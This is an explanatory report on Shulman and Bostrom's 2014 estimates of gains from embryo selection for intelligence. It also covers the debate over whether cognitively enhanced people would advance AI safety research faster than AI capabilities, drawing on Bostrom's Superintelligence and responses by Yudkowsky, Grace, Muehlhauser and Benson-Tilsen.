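# Shulman and Bostrom on embryo selection, and whether smarter humans would speed AI safety or AI capabilities

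## What Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014

Embryo selection for intelligence is a proposed form of human enhancement in which a clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), tests their DNA, and implants the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Since 2014, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed about whether the smarter people it might produce would make advanced AI safer or only make it arrive sooner.

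The numbers behind that disagreement come mostly from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), an eight-page article in *Global Policy*. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford at the time. Shulman worked on the article while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. MIRI announced the preprint in *New Paper* (2013). The abstract discusses human capital, meaning the abilities that make people productive, and does not mention AI. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts" over fifty years, and much larger ones if scientists learned to grow human eggs and sperm from stem cells.

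The argument about AI is in *Superintelligence*, the book Bostrom published the same year. Chapter 2 (pp. 36–44) discusses biological enhancement as one route to intelligence above the present human level, and uses the same estimates. Bostrom considers how enhancement would affect the danger from AI only in chapter 14, where he tentatively concludes that it would help people control a superintelligent machine more than it would help them build one.

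### What a test of an embryo can predict

In IVF, doctors collect eggs, fertilise them in the laboratory and let the embryos grow for a few days. An embryologist can then remove a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA before anyone decides which embryo to implant. Clinics have done this for decades to find missing or extra chromosomes, or single mutations that cause severe disease.

Intelligence, by contrast, has many causes. Thousands of genetic variants each raise or lower it by a tiny amount, and upbringing, illness and chance also affect it. Geneticists find the relevant variants by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people with their test results, then combine the findings into a polygenic score. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) defines the score as a count of the variants a person carries, each weighted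 by the strength of its association with the trait. Simple addition works because most of the genetic influence on intelligence appears to be additive, meaning that a variant contributes about the same amount whatever other variants accompany it. The additive heritability of a trait is the share of the differences between people that such effects account for.

Shulman and Bostrom used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points for the differences among one couple's embryos, half the 15 points found in the general population. Common variants account for about half of the variation in adults' fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems), according to research collected in *SRG 4*, part of a 2014 online reading group on Bostrom's book. Only about half of that genetic variation occurs between full siblings, and the rest lies between families. The variance among embryos is therefore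 about a quarter of the population variance of 225 (15 squared), or 56.25, and the square root of that is 7.5.

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the article, calls this figure conservative because measured IQs within a family have a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points. But siblings' measured IQs also differ because of environment and rare variants, which a score built from common variants doesn't capture. Calling the figure conservative is therefore a little generous, since 7.5 points is close to the largest standard deviation available to such a score.

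### The formula and its diminishing returns

The expected gain from choosing the best of *n* embryos, compared with picking one at random, is a product of three quantities:

expected gain = 7.5 IQ points × *E*(*n*) × *a*

Here *E*(*n*) is the average value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The accuracy *a* is the correlation between the score and the embryo's true genetic value, counting common variants only. It equals 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a useless one. Shulman and Bostrom got their figures by simulating 10 million couples with *a* set to 1, and the formula reproduces them:

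| Embryos (*n*) | *E*(*n*) | Expected gain (IQ points) | Extra gain per added embryo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 0.006 |

A gain of 11.5 points would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 78th. The blog post compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

Going from ten embryos to a thousand multiplies the work by a hundred but only about doubles the gain. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (2016), a cost-benefit analysis by an independent researcher, explains why. The chance that one more embryo will beat all the previous ones falls from roughly one in ten when a couple has ten embryos to about one in a thousand when they have a thousand. Higher scores also become increasingly rare towards the end of the bell curve, so each new best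 embryo tends to beat the previous best by a smaller margin.

These estimates assume a perfect predictor, which nobody had or was close to having in 2014. If common variants account for half of the variation in IQ, a score that explains a share *s* of the variation in IQ has an accuracy of √(*s* / 0.5). A score that explains 2% of the variation, about what the best genetic study of the time allowed, has an accuracy of 0.2, so selecting from ten embryos would gain 2.3 points instead of 11.5. A score that explained a third of the variation would raise the gain to about 9 points. Branwen does a similar calculation in *embryo editing* for a score published in 2013 and finds a gain of at most 2.58 points.

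The expected gain grows with the square root of the variance a score explains, so improving a weak score helps most at first. A couple with five embryos and a score that explains 2% of the variance can expect a gain of 1.7 points. Ten embryos would raise it to 2.3, while a score that explained 4% would raise it to 2.5 with no extra embryos. This matters in practice because an IVF cycle typically yields five embryos, according to *Questions and answers on our paper*, from the lab of Shai Carmi, one of the senior researchers behind the Karavani study. Scores have improved since 2013, but Carmi's group warns that they predict less well between siblings than between strangers, partly because some of their accuracy among strangers reflects ancestry and home environment, which siblings share.

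The formula also leaves out losses after the test. The best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant, and the parents then use the next best. Using records from two groups of IVF patients, Branwen estimated that selecting with a 2016 score would gain 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. For the same score, the formula gives a gain of about 3 points from choosing the best of ten embryos.

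Even with a large average gain, any one child's IQ would still depend heavily on chance. Karavani and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which average parents choose among ten embryos using a score that explains 15% of the variation in IQ. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and about one child in four would fall below the population average. This uncertainty is a serious concern for a family, but it matters less in an argument about whole societies, where individual luck averages out.

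### Iterated embryo selection

With a typical IVF cycle, then, even a perfect score would add less than 10 points. The much larger figures in the 2014 article depend on stem cell-derived gametes, which are eggs or sperm grown in the laboratory from stem cells. One use for them would be to give a couple hundreds of embryos to choose from. The more radical use is iterated embryo selection, which packs several generations of selective breeding into a few years of laboratory work:

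1. A laboratory reads the DNA of a batch of embryos and keeps those with the highest scores.
2. Technicians take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm. Shulman and Bostrom allowed six months or less for this.
3. They fertilise the new eggs with the new sperm to make a fresh batch of embryos.
4. They score the new batch and begin again, and they send embryos to a womb only after the last round.

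Shulman had already described iterated embryo selection in 2009, according to the Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry *iterated embryo selection*. A commenter in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, an online discussion of who thought of the idea first, traces it to a 1998 paper by Haley and Visscher on using genetic markers in breeding.

Iterated embryo selection avoids the diminishing returns of a single large batch because each cross reshuffles the parents' DNA. Two selected embryos carry different sets of favourable variants, and some of their offspring inherit more of them than either parent had. Each round therefore selects from a group with a higher average and new variation. Selecting the best of a thousand embryos in one batch gives 24.3 IQ points, but splitting the same thousand into a hundred rounds of ten would in principle give far more. At six months a round,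 five rounds take two and a half years, compared with more than a century for five ordinary human generations.

Shulman and Bostrom give a gain of less than 65 IQ points for five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos, and less than 130 for ten rounds. These figures are close to the gain from one round multiplied by the number of rounds (about 58 and 115 points), and the real gain would be smaller for several reasons.

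As favourable variants spread through the batch, the embryos become more alike, so later rounds of selection have a spread of less than 7.5 points to work with. Some useful variants are also lost by chance. Inbreeding is a further problem because harmful recessive variants do damage when a child inherits two copies. Unless the laboratory starts with many donors, it has to use part of its selection to remove these variants, which leaves less for raising intelligence.

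Geneticists also fit the score to people who already exist. About one person in 135,000 has an IQ of 165. An IQ of 230 is more than eight standard deviations above the mean, and on a normal curve we would expect nobody in history to have reached it. Nobody knows whether effects measured in the ordinary range keep adding up that far out, or what an IQ number would mean there. According to the reading group's summary, Bostrom still thought genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

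The bounds also assume a technique that did not exist for humans in 2014. Branwen judged that it would need several breakthroughs in basic biology, and saw no trend in stem cell research that could be used to forecast a date. The 65 and 130 points are therefore calculated upper limits on the gain if everything worked, and they don't indicate how likely that is.

### How many parents would use it, and how soon

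The effect on society depends on both the gain per child and how many children receive it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore made a table of effects by strength of the technology and level of adoption: about 0.25% of births, 10%, and more than 90%. With selection of the best of two embryos and 0.25% adoption, they expected a negligible effect on society over one generation, and thought the public controversy would matter more than the children's direct impact. With the best of ten and 10% adoption, they expected enhanced students to make up a large fraction of Harvard's undergraduates. With the best of a hundred and adoption above 90%, they expected the raw IQs typical of eminent scientists to become at least ten times as common within a generation.

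Raising the average by a few points multiplies the number of people above a high threshold, because the bell curve falls steeply far above the mean. This result matters most for AI, since a small group of unusually able people does much of the relevant research.

The higher levels of adoption are the least certain part of the table. *Genetic Interventions*, by Bostrom, cites a 2004 American survey in which only 28% approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence, while 68% approved of doing so to avoid a fatal childhood disease. Shulman and Bostrom replied that attitudes to IVF had once looked much the same. The share of Americans who said they would use IVF if infertile rose from 18% in 1969 to 53% in 1978, after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. This shows that opinion can change quickly, but the comparison is imperfect because IVF gave infertile couples a child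 they could not otherwise have, whereas selection for intelligence would ask fertile couples to undergo an expensive and invasive procedure for a few expected IQ points. Branwen doubts that more than about a tenth of Americans would ever do so.

Time is the other limit. In *Superintelligence* (ch. 2, p. 43), Bostrom describes three successive delays. Researchers would need five to ten years to gather enough genetic data for effective selection; the physicist Stephen Hsu had very roughly estimated that this would take a million people's genomes. Parents would need about ten more years to adopt the practice in significant numbers. The children would then need 20 to 25 years to grow up and start productive work. These delays add up to 35 to 45 years, or sometime between 2049 and 2059 if counted from 2014. Stem cell-derived gametes might take much longer to develop than the genetic data would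 take to gather, so the largest gains would come later still.

Bostrom therefore expected embryo selection to have little effect on society before the middle of the century. According to the reading group's account of the book, AI experts at the time tended to expect human-level AI at about the same date. If these 2014 forecasts were right, the first large cohort of enhanced adults might have started work just as the hardest decisions about AI had to be made.

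## Bostrom's case that enhancement would help safety more

Some enhanced adults who started work in the 2050s would go into AI safety, but others would build AI. Bostrom (2014) accepts in *Superintelligence* that this would bring human-level machines closer. He asks readers to imagine AI research in a world where the average person is the intellectual equal of Alan Turing or John von Neumann (p. 44), and says twice more that smarter people could hasten machine intelligence (pp. 50, 232). But smarter people would also make faster progress on the control problem, his name for how to ensure that a superintelligent machine does what people want (most researchers now call it alignment). Whether enhancement reduces the danger therefore depends on which kind of work it speeds up more.

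Bostrom argues (pp. 228–236) from what he calls the impersonal perspective, which counts everybody equally, whenever they live. From that perspective, existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, matters far more than whether people alive today get to benefit from AI. Someone who gave special weight to the living would have more reason to hurry, because some of them die every year and a superintelligence might save them. In a footnote (p. 301), Bostrom supposes that 1% of people die each year and that creating superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction. Someone who favored the living might then accept a 21% risk to have it a year sooner.

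### Steering technology

Bostrom starts from the principle of differential technological development (p. 230), which is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that reduce it. He had introduced the idea twelve years earlier in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he argued that people evade bans on lucrative technologies but can still influence how fast technologies develop and in what order. For example, vaccines and antiviral drugs should come before new biological weapons.

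Bostrom was bolder about enhancement in 2002. He saw a strong initial case for pursuing intelligence augmentation, along with information technology and surveillance, "as vigorously as possible". He also wanted superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers, so he had little reason to worry that smarter people would hasten it. By 2014 he thought superintelligence would probably be safer if it arrived later, which made hastening it a drawback of enhancement.

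Scientists often object that steering research is futile because someone will develop any feasible and useful technology, whatever one government decides to fund. Bostrom points out that researchers almost never use this argument against an increase in their own funding (p. 229). He then grants its main premise as a "technological completion conjecture", which states that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some technology could provide. In a footnote, he compares research to pouring sand into a box, where the sand piles up first wherever one pours it but fills the whole box if one pours enough (p. 299).

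Even if the conjecture is true, the objection fails for two reasons (p. 230). First, research might stop, and one can't assume otherwise when discussing existential risk. Second, it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and what else exists by then. A new pathogen and its vaccine might both be inevitable, yet many lives would depend on which came first.

We can't decide what to do about enhancement from the principle alone, because enhancement speeds up both a dangerous technology and the work of making it safe. Betz (2017) derives opposite policies from the principle in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of the book. One argument supports slowing enhancement because it is a path to superintelligence, and the other opposes slowing it because enhancement would prepare people to tackle the control problem. Choosing between them requires comparing the sizes of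 the two effects.

### When speed matters

Bostrom gives two reasons why superintelligence would be safer if it came later (pp. 231–232). Researchers would have more time to work on the control problem. Most of the best ideas about that problem were less than about ten years old when he wrote. Helpful social trends, such as falling violence and improving international cooperation, would also have longer to continue. These reasons seem to count against anything that speeds up technology. To see whether they count against enhancement, Bostrom asks what "speeding things up" would mean.

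Bostrom begins with an imaginary "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything (p. 233). If it doubled the speed, AI would arrive in half the time, but so would every safety result, election and asteroid impact. Events would happen in the same order, and nobody would be safer or less safe. Acceleration makes a difference only when some processes speed up relative to others.

Enhancement could not speed up everything, since smarter physicists would not make asteroids arrive sooner. Bostrom therefore introduces a "macro-structural development accelerator", a lever that speeds up large-scale changes in technology, politics and culture but leaves the pace of individual lives alone. Pulling the lever the other way would mean that more generations lived and died before one era gave way to the next. Change was that slow fifty thousand years ago, when a millennium might pass without a significant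 invention even though people's daily lives were eventful.

Whether anyone should speed up development in this way depends on the kind of risk humanity faces (pp. 233–234). A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. Examples include asteroid impacts and, in a world of rival states, nuclear war. If the risk were 0.1% a year, an illustrative figure, the total would be 3.9% over forty years and about 2% over twenty. Faster development reduces such risks, provided it leads to a safer condition.

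A step risk comes from a single transition and ends once the transition is complete. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He thinks the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk if the final stage is fast. The danger would then depend on how people had prepared, and hardly at all on whether the final stage took milliseconds or hours.

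Bostrom judged the state risk of 2014 to be low, and thought an existential catastrophe very unlikely if technology stayed at that level for a decade. A ten-year delay would therefore add little risk, and it might greatly reduce later step risks by allowing more preparation. He concludes that the speed of development matters mainly because it affects how well prepared humanity is when it reaches the dangerous steps (p. 234). He uses "preparedness" to mean how favourable conditions are and how well placed the key decision-makers are to act, regardless of how much effort went into preparing (p. 300).

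*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines the balance between the two kinds of risk more closely. It argues that delaying AI by another year would probably still reduce total risk, because AI is probably the largest step risk. But it advises against a delay of centuries, because returns to alignment research would diminish. Eventually, another year of research would remove less risk than the year added, since someone might develop another dangerous technology in the meantime.

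Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, are more favourable to fast technological growth. If any risky technology already exists, stagnation is not safe, and they find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they add that merely bringing dangerous experiments forward leaves the cumulative risk unchanged. Faster growth makes the experiments more dangerous if doubling the number a year more than doubles the danger a year, that is, if the hazard is convex in the rate of experiments.

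*Superintelligence 27*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, also reports Kenzi Amodei's challenge to his view that state risk is low. The argument starts from the apparent absence of alien civilisations around some 10²² visible stars. Something must usually prevent life from spreading through space. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not runaway AI, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as the civilisation that built it. Other dangers, especially ones that come before AI, would then deserve more weight. The argument depends on a disputed way of reasoning from our own existence, and one participant replied that an AI could destroy its makers without going on to colonise space.

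Higher state risk would help Bostrom's case for enhancement, because an earlier arrival of superintelligence would then have benefits of its own. He assumes low state risk and so addresses the harder version of the question, in which an earlier arrival means less time to prepare.

### Two kinds of preparation

Enhancement would give people less time to prepare but more intelligence to prepare with. Bostrom thinks this could leave them better or worse off, depending on the challenge (pp. 234–235), and he describes a case in which enhancement would do harm.

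Suppose we could predict a new weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Two wars after its invention would carry a total risk of 19%, and five wars 41%. The best preparation would be for nations to learn to live in peace before the weapon was invented. The countries of the European Union learned this only after fighting one another for centuries. Nations might also learn it through slow cultural change or through the shock of smaller disasters. If higher intelligence did little to speed up that learning, enhancement would bring the weapon sooner without making people more peaceful.

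Bostrom thinks the control problem is different. It calls for foresight and theoretical insight, and he sees little that longer historical experience would add. Nobody can learn from an intelligence explosion, the rapid rise of AI from roughly human level to far above it, until it is too late to use the lesson, and history offers few useful precedents. The number of years before it happens may therefore not matter much in itself. He suggests that two other things matter instead (p. 235):

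- (a) how much intellectual progress people have made on the control problem by the time the explosion begins;
- (b) how much skill and intelligence is available at that moment to apply the best solutions and improvise whatever is missing.

Enhancement clearly improves (b). Even if researchers had solved no more of the problem than they would have without it, more capable people would be in charge of using the solutions.

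Its effect on (a) is harder to judge, because enhanced researchers would have fewer years to work in. Bostrom answers that they would have less time only because intellectual work had become faster. If all such work speeds up equally, people still make the same discoveries about control before superintelligence arrives, so enhancement neither helps nor harms on (a). He takes this as his baseline, then offers two reasons to expect a net gain (p. 236).

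Bostrom's first reason is that tasks differ in how far "time can substitute for wit", and solving the control problem may depend more on extreme ability than building AI does. He expected experiments to play a large part in creating machine intelligence, so a moderately able team with enough time could try many designs and keep what works. He saw only a limited role for trial and error in solving the control problem, so extra years would do less to make up for a lack of insight.

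The bell curve shows how large this difference could be. If enhancement raised everybody's IQ by 7.5 points without changing the spread, the number of people above 130 would roughly triple, and the number above 160 would rise more than sevenfold. If AI engineering needed people above 130 and control research needed people above 160, the supply of possible control researchers would grow much faster. These thresholds are invented, and Bostrom gives none. His view that the two kinds of work differ is a judgement, not based on measurements, and he says only that control "may be" especially dependent on extreme ability.

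Bostrom's second reason concerns how many people choose to work on the problem. It takes foresight to see why controlling a machine that does not yet exist matters, and still more judgement to find a promising approach. He therefore expects abler individuals and societies to give the problem higher priority. Enhancement could then help safety even if extra thinking were no more useful there than in engineering, because a larger share of the thinking would go to safety.

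Bostrom's only evidence for this second reason is his anecdotal impression that people seriously interested in the control problem came disproportionately from one extreme end of the intelligence distribution, though he admits there could be other explanations (p. 300). A small, obscure and highly theoretical field would probably attract such people whether or not intelligence made them more concerned about AI. He also predicts that the field will fill with "mediocrities and cranks" if it becomes fashionable.

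### A worked model

A simple model, made up for this report, shows what Bostrom's two reasons have to establish. Suppose superintelligence needs 40 years of capabilities work at today's pace, and safety research advances by one unit a year. Without enhancement, researchers complete 40 units of safety work before superintelligence arrives.

Now suppose enhancement multiplies the speed of capabilities work by *a* and the speed of safety work by *b*. Superintelligence arrives after 40/*a* years, and in each of those years researchers complete *b* units of safety work:

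safety work done by arrival = *b* × 40/*a* = 40*b*/*a*

If *a* is 2, superintelligence arrives after 20 years. The table also includes a process, such as building international institutions, that advances by one unit a year however clever people are.

| Case | Years until arrival | Units of safety work | Units of institution-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enhancement | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 1.5 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
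| *a* = 2, *b* = 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| *a* = 2, *b* = 3 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

In Bostrom's neutral baseline, *b* equals *a*. His first reason implies that greater ability raises a safety researcher's output more than an AI engineer's, and his second implies that more people choose safety research. Either would push *b* above *a*. For example, if enhancement doubled everyone's output and increased the number of safety researchers by half, *b* would be 3 and researchers would finish 60 units.

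The formula covers only factor (a). When *b* equals *a*, enhancement still helps safety, because abler people would be applying the same 40 units of safety research. It could help even when *b* is slightly below *a*, if their skill in the final stage made up for the missing research.

Enhancement halves the time for institution-building in every case. If preparedness were the sum of the two kinds of work, humanity would have 80 units without enhancement, 60 with *b* = 2, and 80 with *b* = 3. Safety research would then have to triple in speed to break even, while capabilities work only doubled. If institutions were indispensable and 20 units of institution-building were too few, no amount of extra safety research would make up the loss.

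*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) offers a related model in which people learn about a dangerous technology partly by developing it and partly by waiting. Restraint is valuable in this model because people may discover while waiting that they should stop. Anything that shortens the wait makes that discovery less likely, unless smarter people also learn faster while they wait.

Bostrom accounts for calendar time in his weapons example, but the neutral baseline addresses only the first of his two reasons why superintelligence would be safer if it arrived later. The first is that researchers need time for the control problem. The second is progress towards peace and cooperation, which might not speed up along with research. He comes closest to addressing this in a footnote, where he says that international trust before the intelligence explosion may also matter (p. 300). If surviving superintelligence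 depends heavily on trust between governments, the problem begins to resemble the weapons case, in which he thinks enhancement would be undesirable.

The model also applies enhancement at full strength from the first year, although enhanced children would not start work for decades.

### A tentative verdict

Bostrom writes that "we might tentatively conclude" that cognitive enhancement is desirable, at least for the existential risks of an intelligence explosion (p. 236). He extends the reasoning to other dangers that call for foresight and reliable abstract thought, but not to those that people overcome by adapting gradually or by building institutions over generations.

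Bostrom also sees risks in enhancement itself. He lists biomedical enhancement tools among the technologies that would be substantially dangerous to develop (p. 231), and notes that a push for cognitive enhancement could also speed up methods for altering other human traits (p. 238). In his closing recommendations, he gives priority to strategic analysis and to building a capable community of researchers and donors (pp. 257–258). He mentions promoting biological enhancement only among other opportunities that may occasionally arise (p. 259).

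Bostrom was more enthusiastic in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a short popular article published in The Conversation in September 2014. He calls enhancing human beings first "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence, and he pairs genetic engineering with better institutions, which the worked model suggests would be needed too. He again grants that smarter people would make machines overtake us sooner, but thinks it better on balance for more competent people to build and oversee those machines, even if they arrive somewhat earlier. He also urges some of the best mathematicians of his own generation to start on the control problem at once, and does not suggest waiting for enhanced people to grow up.

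## The case that enhancement would speed capabilities as much or more

The main argument against Bostrom's conclusion began as an argument about economic growth. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) describes a race between "friendly AI" (FAI), his name for an aligned superintelligence, and unfriendly AI (UFAI). He thought FAI would most likely lose for lack of "serial research depth", because safety researchers need a theory in which each insight builds on the last. UFAI needs no such theory, and its makers can cobble it together from pieces that separate teams work on at the same time. Yudkowsky wrote that "UFAI parallelizes better than FAI". UFAI probably also gains more from raw computing power.

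A richer world employs more researchers and runs more computers, so Yudkowsky concluded that it would reach unfriendly AI sooner without completing the safety theory much sooner. He preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035. Growth also pays for safety research, but he argued that most of the AI research it pays for pushes towards unfriendly AI.

He applied the same reasoning to enhancement in a single paragraph. A fast-growing world might develop enhancement early, but safety researchers would have done less by then, and unfriendly AI would follow sooner afterwards. Enhancement would also produce more geniuses working on both safety and capabilities. He considered enhancement only as a by-product of growth, so he did not address its effect in a world that was not otherwise speeding up.

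### More researchers or faster ones

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director at the time, took up that question three months later. He expected any powerful method of enhancement to spread widely and speed up science and the economy. His view of enhancement therefore depended largely on his view of growth, and he leaned, with regret, towards thinking that slower growth was safer.

Muehlhauser looked for ways in which enhancement might favour safety. Safety researchers could keep a technique to themselves, but he thought this would be very hard to arrange unless the technique carried something like a 10% risk of cancer, so that only the most committed people would accept it. Shulman had suggested to him that enhancement would make AI development depend more on its designers' understanding and less on hardware and accumulated knowledge. Muehlhauser agreed, but doubted the effect was large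 enough to change the outcome.

Katja Grace's *Economic growth and parallelization of work* (2013) accepts Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argues that he had the direction of the effect wrong. When the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person produces more. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, and gets further before a beginner has to take over. Self-driving cars and better coffee lids, for example, give everyone more time to think. Grace writes that growth is "like slowing down time" for the person doing the work. That would help most in a field where insights have to come in order.

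This distinction matters a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the safety theory requires 30 steps that must be done in order and take a year each, while superintelligence requires 400 person-years of work that ten researchers can divide freely.

| Change | Safety theory complete | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 30 | Year 40 |
| Twice as many researchers in both fields | Year 30 | Year 20 |
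| The same researchers, each twice as fast | Year 15 | Year 20 |

Yudkowsky is describing the case in the second row, where capabilities work doubles in speed and safety work does not speed up. Grace is describing the case in the third, where both double in speed and the safety theory is still ready first.

Her reply is open to doubt as a claim about growth, because a theorist is limited mainly by thinking, and coffee lids save little of that. She acknowledges that her conclusion could fail if growth sped up other activities but left people's ability to think and prepare unchanged. Her reply is stronger for enhancement than for growth, because enhancement would act on thinking directly. But enhancement would also increase the number of people able to do research, so some of the second row applies again. Muehlhauser does not address this difference when he moves from growth to enhancement.

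Yudkowsky was not very sure of the premise either. Paul Christiano, who later helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, objected that the argument depended on many claims all being true. Yudkowsky replied by putting the odds at between 2:1 and 4:1 that safety contains problems that require a lot of insight and are hard to divide among people. He called this the main weak point in his case, but thought the opposite view was even weaker.

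Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, gave a version that doesn't rely on the premise. Replying to Yudkowsky, he supposed that unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and receives 10 a year, while friendly AI needs 2,000 and receives 1 a year. Unfriendly AI then arrives in 100 years if neither effort grows, and in about 35 years if both grow by 5% a year.

Safety researchers complete 100 of their 2,000 units in either case, so growth doesn't reduce the amount of work they finish. This is Bostrom's neutral baseline, applied by someone who thinks safety is losing badly. If everything accelerates equally, researchers still finish only a twentieth of the job, and the best hope is that something changes the odds before the deadline. Dai's argument is therefore about calendar time. Growth might make a helpful change more likely in any one year, but he doubted that this would make up for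 65 lost years.

Yudkowsky said the movement of people concerned about AI risk was growing faster than the economy, so every year of delay would improve the ratio of safety work to capabilities work. A participant writing as owencb called this perhaps the strongest argument against economic growth, but added that it depends on how much the movement's growth speeds up when the economy's does. He guessed that it would speed up less than proportionally. For enhancement, the equivalent question is whether abler people would join the movement in greater numbers. If they did, as Bostrom expected, that would weaken the case against enhancement.

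### Smarter without being wiser

Muehlhauser's second worry was that rationality and philosophical skill might not keep rising with IQ above about 140. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could solve the safety problem in 50 to 150 years, without anyone with an IQ of 200, provided they worked on the right questions and were not racing against AI developers. If they failed, he expected the reason to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill. He had met too many very clever people with reckless ideas about what an AI should maximise. He also cited the psychologist Keith Stanovich, whose research separates the ability to reason from the habit of reasoning well.

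If Muehlhauser is right, capabilities work would get the full benefit of enhancement and safety work would get less. A commenter replied that he was asking the wrong question. Even if ordinary clever people could eventually solve the safety problem, it matters how often a team wrongly believes it has built a safe machine. A more intelligent team might make that mistake less often, and would be more likely to notice trouble in time.

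In 2009, a contributor to LessWrong, the online forum where most of this debate took place, proposed enhancement as a way to reduce existential risk. Sceptics said people are attached to their false beliefs and would use extra intelligence to defend them. The contributor cited a comparison of 137 countries, in which countries with higher average intelligence had higher rates of atheism. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on human enhancement, pointed to a similar study that linked intelligence and education with democracy and the rule of law.

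These comparisons are weak evidence. Rich countries also differ from poor ones in schooling, health and government. Discussing a related study of American states, a commenter noted that good government may raise test scores by improving schools. A 2008 paper by Stanovich and Richard West is more relevant because it compares individuals. It found that more intelligent people avoided some well-known reasoning errors but were about as prone as others to many more.

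Another objection in the 2009 exchange concerned how many people enhancement would add at each level of ability. Suppose it takes more intelligence to make a dangerous technology safe than to create it. Enhancement would enlarge both the group able to create it and the group able to make it safe, but by different factors. One participant thought that moderately intelligent, well-meaning people were the most likely source of accidents with AI or biotechnology, so producing more of them would add to the danger. Vladimir Nesov answered that knowing both groups will grow does not show which effect is larger. On a bell curve, the group above the higher threshold grows by the larger factor, as in the earlier example with thresholds of 130 and 160. The objection therefore supports Bostrom unless the two thresholds are close together or safety takes less intelligence than creation.

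Defenders of enhancement also used the reversal test, which Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord devised to check for status quo bias. Under this test, anyone who thinks more intelligence would be harmful should say whether less would be better and, if not, explain why the present level is best. One critic replied that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction would do damage until society caught up. He later conceded that a sudden change could also do good directly, though he thought this highly unlikely. His point matters more for AI than for most subjects because people might have to make the hardest decisions while society was still adjusting.

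### Where able people go

The arguments so far assume that each researcher's field is already fixed. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on methods of enhancement, reports that several people have asked him whether it would just produce "more smart people who will work on making" unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person. He defends enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects the best arguments he could find against his position on human intelligence amplification (HIA). He rejects many of them as stated, but says that some give him real pause.

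Benson-Tilsen divides capabilities research into training very large models and more speculative work. Companies that train very large models offer high salaries and prestige, and people kept joining them even after warnings about AI had become common. Enhanced children would grow up with the same warnings and incentives. Speculative research pays less, but it offers difficult technical puzzles that one person can attack alone, which very clever people tend to enjoy. It also depends more on rare ideas, so enhancement would speed it up more. He considers it especially dangerous because a theorist with an ordinary computer is harder for regulators to find than a large data centre.

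Capabilities researchers can also quickly test whether a change improved a system, and they can combine a new training method with many existing designs. Alignment researchers, on this view, face problems that mostly appear only in machines nobody has built, and much of their progress is learning which approaches cannot work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to P versus NP, a famously hard question in computer science, where a newcomer has to learn why whole families of proofs fail before trying a new one. Until they learn this, additional researchers mostly repeat one another's mistakes.

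He infers that alignment would benefit mainly from more extremely intelligent people, whereas capabilities research can also use a larger number of fairly intelligent ones. Bostrom also expected safety to depend more on extreme ability, but he took that as a reason for optimism. Who is right depends partly on how strong the enhancement is and on whether the most gifted people go into alignment.

Incentives make enhancement harmful in this argument only if they pull enhanced people towards capabilities more strongly than they pull today's researchers. Suppose 100 people work on capabilities and 10 on safety. If enhancement adds 110 people of equal ability who divide in the same proportion, both fields double and the amount of safety work done before superintelligence stays the same. If it adds 105 who divide 20 to 1, capabilities still doubles but safety grows only by half, which cuts safety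 work from 40 units to 30 in the earlier model. The argument therefore requires the newcomers to favour capabilities more heavily than the present workforce does, and showing that most clever people who enter AI work on capabilities doesn't establish this. Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to fear it but no measurements.

Even an equal acceleration could do harm. An aligned superintelligence requires most of the advances that an unaligned one does, plus a solution to alignment, so Benson-Tilsen's critic expects unaligned superintelligence to come first at today's relative speeds, and to come sooner if everything speeds up. Political safeguards would not speed up at all, because most legislators and voters would have been born too early for enhancement and would take as long as ever to understand the danger and negotiate rules. Researchers might then escape regulation altogether, as tax evaders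 can when enforcement falls too far behind. Bostrom's neutral baseline does not account for how much calendar time institutions have left.

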